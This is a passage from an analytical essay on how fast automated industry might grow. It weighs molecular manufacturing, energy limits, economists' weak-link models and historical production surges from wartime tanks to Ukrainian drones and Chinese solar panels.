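Davidson and Hadshar also ask whether ordinary improvement could let robots multiply as fast as living things before the Earth can support no more of them. They start with a doubling time of one year and fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far. If each robot used about 100 watts, as the human body does, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, a billion-fold increase. They then apply the experience curve, assuming that the doubling time halves after every one to five doublings of production.

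The starting point matters a great deal. There are few humanoid robots today, but there are a great many factories, mines and power stations, and these have to multiply too. If the whole industrial system can grow only 1,000- to 10,000-fold, the limit Davidson and Hadshar put on world energy use, it gets far less practice:

| Doublings of production that halve the doubling time | Final doubling time after billion-fold growth | Final doubling time after 1,000- to 10,000-fold growth |
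|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 2 to 3 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 2.5 to 5 weeks |
| 1 | less than a second | 1 to 9 hours |

A robot population cannot plausibly double in less than a second, so the curve must fail before it reaches that point. In the middle row, the doubling time still falls to a few weeks when the whole system has to grow, but only at the very end, when little growth remains. Gains in energy efficiency would leave room for more doublings.

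### Molecular manufacturing

The last stage in Davidson and Hadshar's forecast is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, call this stage atomically precise manufacturing. The idea goes back to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, Carl Feynman's father, who said that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". Freitas and Merkle recount that he imagined a remote-controlled machine shop that would make a quarter-size copy of itself, as the first step towards machines small enough to move atoms.

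Eric Drexler, an engineer, developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and position them so that each reaction added a few atoms in a planned place. He expected these machines to be fast for the same reason that a small robot arm is. In the earlier book, he reasons that an arm 50 million times shorter than a human arm could move back and forth about 50 million times as often. If a machine of a billion atoms could place a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is within a factor of two or so of the doubling time of the fastest bacteria.

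Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, set out two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the problem of "fat fingers", was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the point where the bond forms. A machine that controlled all of them would need many fingers, and there would be no room for them because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms. The second, "sticky fingers", was that some atoms would bond to the machine and not come off.

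Drexler and several colleagues replied that no machine needs a finger for each atom. Enzymes hold molecules in position and join them precisely, and the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, does so by following instructions. In a 2003 debate with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said they work in water, where chemistry can't produce steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that he had proposed rigid machinery that would guide the molecules with no liquid around them, not enzymes in water. Smalley thought this would fail because pushing two molecules together along a few directions leaves most of their atoms' movements uncontrolled, so the desired reaction would seldom follow.

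Neither of them settled the question. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build things to a plan, but not that a machine could build hard materials without water. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that such manufacturing might reach. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, but that is far short of making a machine that can build another machine.

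Errors could add to the 17 minutes. At one mistake per million placements, a copy of a billion atoms would contain about a thousand mistakes, and the machine would have to tolerate them or take time to repair them. The first assemblers might also lack the speed that comes with small size. Freitas and Merkle expect the first simple one to be a large device, perhaps a modified scanning probe microscope, which would work very slowly because it might have to move large components to place each tiny part.

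### Energy and heat

Even error-free machines would need energy, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas considered the fear that tiny replicators might consume the living world. He assumed that turning living matter into replicators would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would give off more heat, so people could detect them sooner.

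The table gives a rough idea of how much power each kilogram of replicators would use for fast doubling in general, again assuming that each new kilogram takes 100 megajoules to make. The last column assumes a sunny site where solar panels deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, a figure from Binder's design for a cheap solar power system.

| Doubling time | Power per kilogram | Mass that one square metre of panel could support |
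|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19,000 watts | 2 grams |
| 1 day | 800 watts | 50 grams |
| 1 week | 115 watts | 350 grams |
| 6 weeks | 19 watts | 2.1 kilograms |

Nothing resembling industry could double every hour on solar power, because the panels, machines and stored materials together could weigh no more than 2 grams per square metre. Weekly doubling looks hard, but the weight limit doesn't rule it out. Replicators that consumed fuel or living matter could go faster until they used it up or overheated. A process that needed less energy per kilogram would loosen all these limits in proportion.

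Binder's own analysis of nanotechnology also allows for doubling in weeks or days. Molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, which would keep doubling times at weeks. If the machines did all their work where they collected their energy, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production based on energy requirements alone.

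### Routes that nobody has foreseen

Everything so far concerns technology that somebody has described. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, would not be limited to that. They compare people today to Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who could not have foreseen guns. They think people can expect a superintelligence to find powerful physical technology without knowing what it will be, just as someone can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. Living cells make this more plausible because they show that matter can do things no engineer can yet copy.

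The argument is a good reason not to assume that the fastest route anyone has identified is the fastest possible. It also weakens the common objection that a forecast of very fast change must be wrong if its supporters can't explain each step. If many routes might exist and a far more capable mind is searching for them, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance that any particular route people have examined works.

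But the claim that an unknown route exists doesn't supply a date or a probability. A forecaster can estimate how long a solar factory would take to copy itself because the factory has known parts, materials and steps. An unknown route gives the forecaster none of these to work from, so it might take an afternoon or forty years. In the chess comparison, people trust the program to win because they know the rules and have seen it win thousands of games, but nobody has seen a superintelligence invent anything. The Spanish guns came out of about two centuries of European gunmaking, so the Aztecs' surprise doesn't show how long the guns took to develop.

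Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would shorten those two centuries by thinking faster and wasting fewer attempts. How much it could shorten them depends on how many experiments it would still need. Progress in predicting protein shapes gives each side some support. Biologists had worked on the problem for half a century before DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved it for single proteins in 2020. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over those same fifty years.

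## The case for decades of gradual change

Most people who expect gradual change accept that AI may keep improving. Some think firms and institutions will need decades to reorganise around it, however capable it becomes. Others, mostly economists, think output will rise slowly for as long as people must do part of the work. Either argument could be right without the other. For example, a company might use every new system on the day it is released and still have to wait for people to do the one job that no system can do.

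### From a working model to a changed industry

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the argument about reorganisation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will go through the same stages as earlier technologies, and that better AI will do little to shorten most of them. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

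The stages are invention, which produces new methods and models; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and households. Innovation is slow because developers have to learn from use. A program that works in a demonstration can fail in ways nobody discovers until customers rely on it. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Where a failure could kill someone, developers have to expand use gradually. A self-driving car company needs a lot of road data to make its cars safer, but can't responsibly put many on the road until they are safe. Invention has a similar limit wherever a new ability depends on knowledge nobody has written down, such as how a particular office actually works.

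Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into two parts in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Individual users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Changes to organisations and laws are much less predictable, because many parties have to act together. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, and that were therefore not holding it back.

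Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the AI's design, though they admit in a footnote that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong. The argument is therefore hard to test against benchmark scores. The useful evidence is how long organisations took to change in the past and how long they are taking now.

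### Why electric factories took forty years

The main historical example of gradual change is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and a few factories were using electric motors within about two years. But in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity driving American factory machinery, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share did not pass half until around 1920. Warren Devine, in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), puts it at about 78 percent in 1929.

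A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to each machine, and through holes in the floors to more shafts above. The whole system turned even if only one machine was working, and a broken belt or a repair could stop an entire department. Builders made factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short. Managers put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine, even if that didn't suit the order of the work.

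Factory owners who bought an electric motor usually began by putting it where the steam engine had been and keeping the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else. Many then divided their machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft of its own. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because the machines could then stand anywhere. A firm could put up a light, single-storey building with windows in the roof and cranes overhead, arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them, and stop one without stopping the rest.

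Few owners wanted to tear down a steam-powered mill that still worked, so the new layout spread first in young industries that were building new plants anyway. Electricity from central stations also had to become cheap, and architects and engineers had to learn to design buildings for the new layout. These conditions came together in the 1920s. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher from 1919 to 1929 than in the decade before, and David attributes roughly half of that rise to the spread of electric motors.

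Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could have bought the design of an efficient electric factory in 1890, because people had to work it out over years of trial in real plants. But much of the delay came from old buildings that were too good to scrap, and an automated industry that mostly builds new plants would avoid that part. AI might also help to redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor can't do. Binder expects the spread of AGI to look more like the arrival of skilled workers than like the spread of cars or trains. He thinks it would take a few years at worst, which he considers a minor delay because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His reply applies only to AI that can do everything a skilled worker does, and he writes that current systems are not close to that. Until AI reaches that level, people have to reorganise the work, and the electric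 factory is a fair guide to how slowly they may do it.

### What past automation did for growth

Economists who expect gradual change point out that much faster computers have not sped up economic growth. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford notes that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed close to 2 percent a year over that period. Jones attributes this to weak links, the slow steps that limit the whole process. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

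Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them essential, each performed by either people or machines. No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and rate how far machines had taken over each one. By these ratings, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

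When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which by itself makes labour more effective. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, machines taking over 1.7 percent of human tasks a year should raise the effectiveness of labour by about 2.4 percent a year. In official statistics it rose by 2.3 percent a year, which leaves no room for people getting better at any particular task. Jones and Tonetti find this believable, because the statistics already allow for longer schooling, and a graduate today is probably not much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay without a computer. Machines must have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

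Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at that pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital do not explain, actually grew by 1.2 percent a year. Without new automation, at least 87 percent of that growth to 2023 would not have happened. Once the machines' third of the work had become almost free, making it cheaper still would have saved almost nothing, and people would have gone on doing the other two-thirds much as they did in 1950.

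This result can support either side. It suggests that most productivity growth comes from handing tasks to machines, which AI could speed up. If machines took over 10 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give growth in output per person of roughly 15 percent a year, provided investment rose enough to keep capital's share of income steady. But machines went from doing a third of the tasks to four-fifths without growth taking off. Better machines add little when the tasks they do are already automated. Consistent with this, computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even as firms used vastly more computing.

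The figure of 87 percent is much less certain than the general point. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti assumed that one task could more easily make up for a shortage of another, and so got 134 percent, which would mean that productivity would have fallen. In February, Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarised their answer as "around half". The March version gives anything from 57 to 134 percent, depending on how easily tasks can make up for each other. The figure also depends heavily on the chatbot's ratings, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If machines actually took over tasks at half the rated speed, they improved faster than people by only 0.1 points a year, not 3.6. The minimum loss that the method can establish then falls to about 3 percent of productivity growth, although the true loss could be higher.

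### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation helps produce new ideas and new ideas make more automation possible. If machines keep improving at the rate of the business sector as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to just 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless there are tasks that only people can ever do. If there are, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

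Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent growth by 2040, higher than in the March version. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

Besides the weak links, the acceleration is also slow because Jones and Tonetti's simulated economy always invests 20 percent of its output. It starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year, so the stock initially grows by 3 percent a year. If the same economy reinvested everything, the stock would grow by 35 percent a year and double in about two years. Binder's doubling times depend on the assumption that, once machines can replace workers, owners will choose to reinvest far more than they do today. Jones and Tonetti's simulations cannot show whether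 he is right, because they keep the investment rate fixed.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects much less from AI than either of these scenarios. His method, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews alongside more optimistic ones, combines evidence about which tasks AI can affect with estimates of the costs it saves. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will affect a little under 5 percent of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

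Acemoglu's estimate assumes that AI stays roughly as useful as it was when he made it. Binder, who evidently means Acemoglu but doesn't name him, objects that a forecast of about 1 percent of GDP over a decade comes from "essentially freezing 2023 capabilities for 10 years". The calculation is reasonable for AI that writes, summarises and answers customers as the systems of 2023 did. But we can learn almost nothing from it about an industrial explosion, because it leaves out robots and any large improvement in AI after 2023, both of which an explosion would need.

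### How much depends on the share

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links, the slow tasks that limit total output. Under the bottleneck formula, machines that do a share *s* of the work infinitely fast can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely productive software would multiply the total by only 1.02. Automating 30 percent of all work would multiply it by 1.43, and automating 95 percent would multiply it by 20.

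Jones and Tonetti use a more general version,

(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>.

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as the bottleneck formula.

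| Share of work automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 (bottleneck formula) | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30 percent | 1.2 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Most estimates of how easily firms can replace labour with capital lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, arguing that the right figure for individual tasks must be lower than these estimates, which include the effect of automating new tasks. There is therefore little evidence for the last column. In the other two, the answer depends mainly on whether machines can do a third of the work or nearly all of it. How soon they can do it also matters. Output that rose 20-fold over 20 years would double every 4.6 years, while the same rise over a century would be ordinary growth of 3 percent a year.

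The formula also leaves out what happens to workers whom machines replace. In one example, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output rises by only 18 percent, because everything else stays as it was. But if the office workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour available for those jobs would double, and the same method would give a rise of about 48 percent.

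Binder's main reply to the weak-link argument is that production could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in twenty. This relies on workers moving into the remaining tasks, though he adds that somebody would probably have automated those too by then. He expects output to double in well under two years even with construction delays, so a 20-fold expansion would take less than nine years. That isn't long to retrain most of the workforce or to automate the jobs that had resisted every earlier attempt. An accountant can't take over from an electrician next month, and people find it harder to change professions as they get older. The 20-fold figure is therefore a ceiling, and shortages of particular skills could slow growth long before the economy reached it.

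*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

### Whether heavy industry needs the rest of the economy

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a manufacturing engineer, questions whether the share should be measured across the whole economy. The formula assumes that every sector has to grow together, but industries that mine ore, refine metal and build machines could grow tenfold while hospitals and law firms stayed the same size, because robots don't need medical care or child care. The share that matters for industrial growth would then be the share of human work in those industries' own supply chain. Binder likewise considers it irrelevant to his growth rates whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters.

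A commenter on the post thought such a group would be very hard to separate from the rest of the economy, which is the closure problem again. Almost every product is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so an independent group would need most of the sectors of a large country. The engineer conceded that the limit of 1/(1 − *s*) would hold until the group made enough of its own inputs. The group could buy some inputs, most obviously semiconductors, from outside for a while.

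The engineer and the commenters also discussed which factory jobs still need people. Robots are bad at handling anything floppy, so people still fit the bundles of wires in cars. The engineer's solution is to get rid of the wires. Makers of electric cars already use rigid metal conductors for many high-voltage parts, and a machine can stack and bolt those. Similarly, refrigerator makers avoid handling sheets of foam by forming the foam inside the wall. Redesign can turn a human task into a machine task without any improvement in robots, so today's weak links may not be permanent. But someone has to redesign each product and then the plant that makes it, and that kind of work delayed the gains from electric motors.

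The share may be rising quickly for office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough. Even that wouldn't automate most jobs outright. If a job consisted of 20 such tasks and AI succeeded at each one 95 percent of the time, it would complete all 20 only about 36 percent of the time, so people would still have to check the work. The study also covered only text-based tasks, so it provides little evidence about physical work such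 as operating furnaces or installing wiring.

### How much people are using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the diffusion of a product depends on how much people use it and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, as AI boosters often point out, but a year later the number had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

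*AI as Normal Technology* also reports that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic quotes these figures and says the paper's measures were chosen to make adoption look slow. Hours are the better measure for judging the effect on output, but a single low figure doesn't show how fast use is growing.

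Even heavy use of AI could raise output much less than it speeds up individual tasks. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is testing, review and deciding what to build. By the bottleneck formula, tripling the speed of coding would raise the number of releases by only about 29 percent, and infinitely fast coding would raise it by 50 percent.

A software firm also has to find people with time to try its programs. Automated factories that supply one another with machines would not need to find human customers for each new one, but they would still have to test and ship it and get it running before it could add to their growth.

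## How fast weapons, power systems and factories have been built

Several times in the past century, an industry has grown very quickly because a government or a large market badly wanted its products. These episodes are the nearest thing to a test of the growth forecasts, since they involved real factories, human workers and ordinary technology. Denain and Rivière (2026) collected some of them in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They give each case a yearly multiplier, the factor by which annual output grew each year after a sudden rise in demand. If the multiplier is *m*, output doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *m* months, so fighter production that grows 2.8-fold a year doubles about every eight months.

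The table sets five of their wartime cases beside Ukraine's drones, some civil programmes and the American economy during the Second World War.

| What grew | When | By how much | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | Second World War | 4.65-fold a year | 5.4 months |
| US tanks | Second World War | 4.47-fold a year | 5.6 months |
| US fighter planes | Second World War | 2.8-fold a year | 8 months |
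| Ukrainian drones | 2024 to 2026 | 2.2 million to 10 million a year (2026 is a forecast) | 11 months |
| Soviet tanks | Second World War | 1.91-fold a year | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells | After Russia's 2022 invasion | 1.7-fold a year | 16 months |
| Solar panels made in China | 2020 to 2023 | 125 to 499 gigawatts a year | 18 months |
| Solar capacity installed in China | End of 2020 to end of 2024 | 253 to 887 gigawatts | 2.2 years |
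| French nuclear electricity | 1980 to 1985 | 61 to 224 terawatt-hours a year | 2.7 years |
| US industrial production | August 1939 to January 1943 | 1.89-fold | 3.7 years |
| US economic output | 1939 to 1944 | 1.92-fold | 5.3 years |
| US steel | 1941 to 1944 | 83 to 90 million tons a year | about 26 years |

The fastest increases started from very low output. American factories made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, according to *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996). That is about six and a half doublings in three years. Growth then stopped, and *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, which directed American war industry, puts 1944 output at 17,565 tanks.

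The choice of starting point can change a doubling time a lot. *U.S. Production in World War II* counts 5,865 American aircraft of all kinds in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944, so output doubled every 15 months. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* compares only the 921 warplanes of 1939 with 96,318 aircraft in 1944, which gives a doubling time of nine months. Weight is a better measure than either count, because a 1944 bomber took far more work than a small plane. By the War Production Board's figures, the industry made 95 million pounds of airframes in the 18 months to December 1941 and about ten times as much in the 12 months of 1944, so output by weight doubled roughly every ten months.

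Some of this growth had also begun before demand rose. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year in the earlier period that Denain and Rivière use for comparison. In the cases they consider most relevant to robots, the amount by which output multiplied each year rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber was far above that range, going from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year.

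### What made wartime production fast

American industry already had many of the plants and workers it needed for war production. Car companies switched theirs to making tanks, trucks and aircraft engines, and households went without new cars and appliances. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending on durable goods fell by 62 percent between 1941 and 1944. At the start, industry could also hire from the unemployed, who still numbered 5 million at the end of 1941 despite large war orders from Britain and other countries, according to *Industrial Mobilization*.

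The US government took most of the financial risk. It paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting aircraft plants, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A private firm would have hesitated to build a huge bomber factory that it might need for only three years. With public money, aircraft makers expanded their floor space from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943.

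Ford's Willow Run plant, near Detroit, took about three years from the start of construction to reach its target output. Ford began building it in 1941 to make B-24 bombers the way it made cars, with special tools for each part and a moving assembly line. That method depends on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the bomber, and each change required costly alterations to the line. Ford also had to train thousands of people who had never worked on an aircraft. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes problems that continued into 1943, when critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". The plant reached its target in April 1944, when workers finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours.

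Ford finished a bomber every hour by working on many at once. Each bomber took much longer than an hour to build, since it had more than 300,000 rivets and passed through many stations on the line. The Army dealt with the design changes by letting factories build batches of identical aircraft and then flying them to separate modification centres, where mechanics made the latest changes by hand. This kept the assembly lines moving but took a lot of labour.

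Across the United States, factory construction peaked more than a year before munitions production did. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and began to decline after the third quarter of that year. Munitions production peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. The delay is a useful measure of how long new plants take to become productive when almost everyone involved is trying to move quickly.

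Shortages also moved from one part of the supply chain to another. In 1940 the United States lacked factories and machine tools. Once manufacturers had the tools, they could use metal faster than the mills could supply it. When the metal came, they ran short of bearings, valves and small motors. By 1944 the main problem was finding workers with particular skills in particular towns. For the first 20 months after the country entered the war, more products missed their schedules than met them.

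Munitions output grew 3.7-fold in 1942 and 1.8-fold in 1943 despite these shortages, so bottlenecks don't rule out very fast growth. But planners relieved them by moving people, metal and machines from less urgent work, which is only possible while there is less urgent work to take them from.

The economist Alexander Field finds that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories had to switch so suddenly to different products. A rubber shortage made the decline worse, because Japan had cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber by April 1942 and the United States had effectively no source of its own.

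Synthetic rubber is the closest wartime case to building a new industry rather than converting an existing one. Chemists already knew how to make it, but there were hardly any plants. The War Production Board records output of 8,383 tons in 1941, 22,434 in 1942, 231,722 in 1943 and 753,111 in 1944. Output doubled every five or six months on average over that period, but growth was uneven. Production less than tripled in 1942, while contractors were building the plants, then grew tenfold in 1943 as the plants opened. From the second quarter of 1944 it hardly rose.

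### Drones and shells for Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year, and he set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier, he had given 10 million as the total he expected by the end of the year (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*), so the figure is a forecast. Ukrainian officials put output in 2024 at about 2.2 million. If the forecast is right, production will have doubled about every 11 months.

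Other counts don't match this one well. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 or 9 million FPV drones in 2026. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually into a target. The article adds that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones, which would put the total far above 10 million.

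The defence ministry's latest figures, from October 2026, cover drone purchases, not production. Its procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and signed contracts for 5.5 times as many. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) wrongly reports the first figure as a 370 percent rise in national output. Receiving 3.7 times as many drones is a rise of 270 percent, and because army units and charities also buy drones, the agency's share could grow without any change in output. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) applies the 3.7-fold figure specifically to FPV drones, and says contracts for them already exceeded the 2025 total by 54 percent.

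Despite these doubts, output has clearly grown several-fold in two years, during a war and under bombardment, partly because a small workshop can assemble a drone from purchased motors, batteries and circuit boards, many of them from China. Denain and Rivière write that FPV production started in workshops, with no traditional factories, and passed 2 million a year. But their table shows world FPV production growing only 1.32-fold a year, which would double it every 30 months. That is close to their figure for drones of all kinds, so the FPV row probably includes hobbyists' camera drones.

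Artillery shells are also simple compared with a bomber, but American and European output took about 16 months to double. Governments had ordered few shells for decades, so manufacturers had little spare capacity, and the United States had stopped making the explosive TNT in the 1980s. Many manufacturers also waited for multi-year contracts before building new plants. A shell maker needs forges and an explosives works, so it can't start with a few benches and borrowed space as Ukraine's drone makers could.

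### French reactors and Chinese solar panels

France carried out the fastest large nuclear programme of any Western country. In March 1974, after oil prices rose steeply, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer committed the country to generating most of its electricity from nuclear power. The state utility, Électricité de France, ordered reactors of a few standard designs in batches from a single manufacturer, Framatome. It built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts and then 20 of about 1,300. Between 1980 and 1985, their yearly output rose from 61 to 224 terawatt-hours, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds.

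A typical reactor took about six years to build, yet output doubled every 2.7 years. The utility could do this because it had many reactors under construction at once and the rest of the French economy was paying for them. A self-expanding industry would have to pay for new plants out of what its existing plants produced. If it committed the whole cost of a plant six years before the plant opened, each working plant would have to produce enough to pay for about 1.2 new plants a year for the industry to double every 2.7 years. In the figures Davidson and Hadshar use, American factories' annual value added is only about half the value of their capital.

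French nuclear output levelled off after nuclear power reached about three-quarters of the country's electricity, because there was little left for it to replace.

Solar panels are small and easy to make in large numbers, and China's output of them doubled every 18 months between 2020 and 2023. Chinese factories made panels with a total capacity of about 125 gigawatts in 2020 and 499 gigawatts in 2023, according to the national industry association. Growth then fell below 20 percent in 2024. The factories could have made far more panels than customers worldwide wanted, and many manufacturers were selling at a loss.

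Solar installation in China grew more slowly than manufacturing, with total capacity doubling every 2.2 years. Thousands of crews can work on separate solar farms without waiting for one another, so the limit was often permission to connect or the price on offer. In May 2025 developers connected about 93 gigawatts, compared with an average of 23 gigawatts a month in 2024, because they were rushing to beat a change in the rules for pricing their electricity. In June, after the deadline, they connected about 14. Some of the May total came from projects that were ready earlier or that developers hurried forward, so the country couldn't have kept up that pace. But the size of the jump suggests that builders could have worked much faster than they usually did.

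### Factories and data centres

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is probably the most quoted example of fast construction. Denain and Rivière put the time from groundbreaking to trial production at eight months. Other accounts say that Tesla built the plant in 168 days, but news reports at the time counted these as working days between the permit and the finished plant. At five working days a week, that is almost eight months, so the two figures probably describe roughly the same period. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and handed over the first cars from the plant at the end of December, so the interval that matters for growth, from committing resources to delivering a product, was closer to a year.

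Tesla also had advantages that a new industry would lack. It was copying a car it already made in California, and Shanghai had experienced builders, nearby suppliers and a local government that wanted the factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car or robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build if money were not a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more.

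Converting an old plant can save much of the time needed to build a new one. Denain and Rivière report that Ford switched its 3-million-square-foot factory in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. They estimate that a full refit of an American assembly plant takes six to ten months. Conversion saves less time in China, where builders can put up a new factory almost as quickly.

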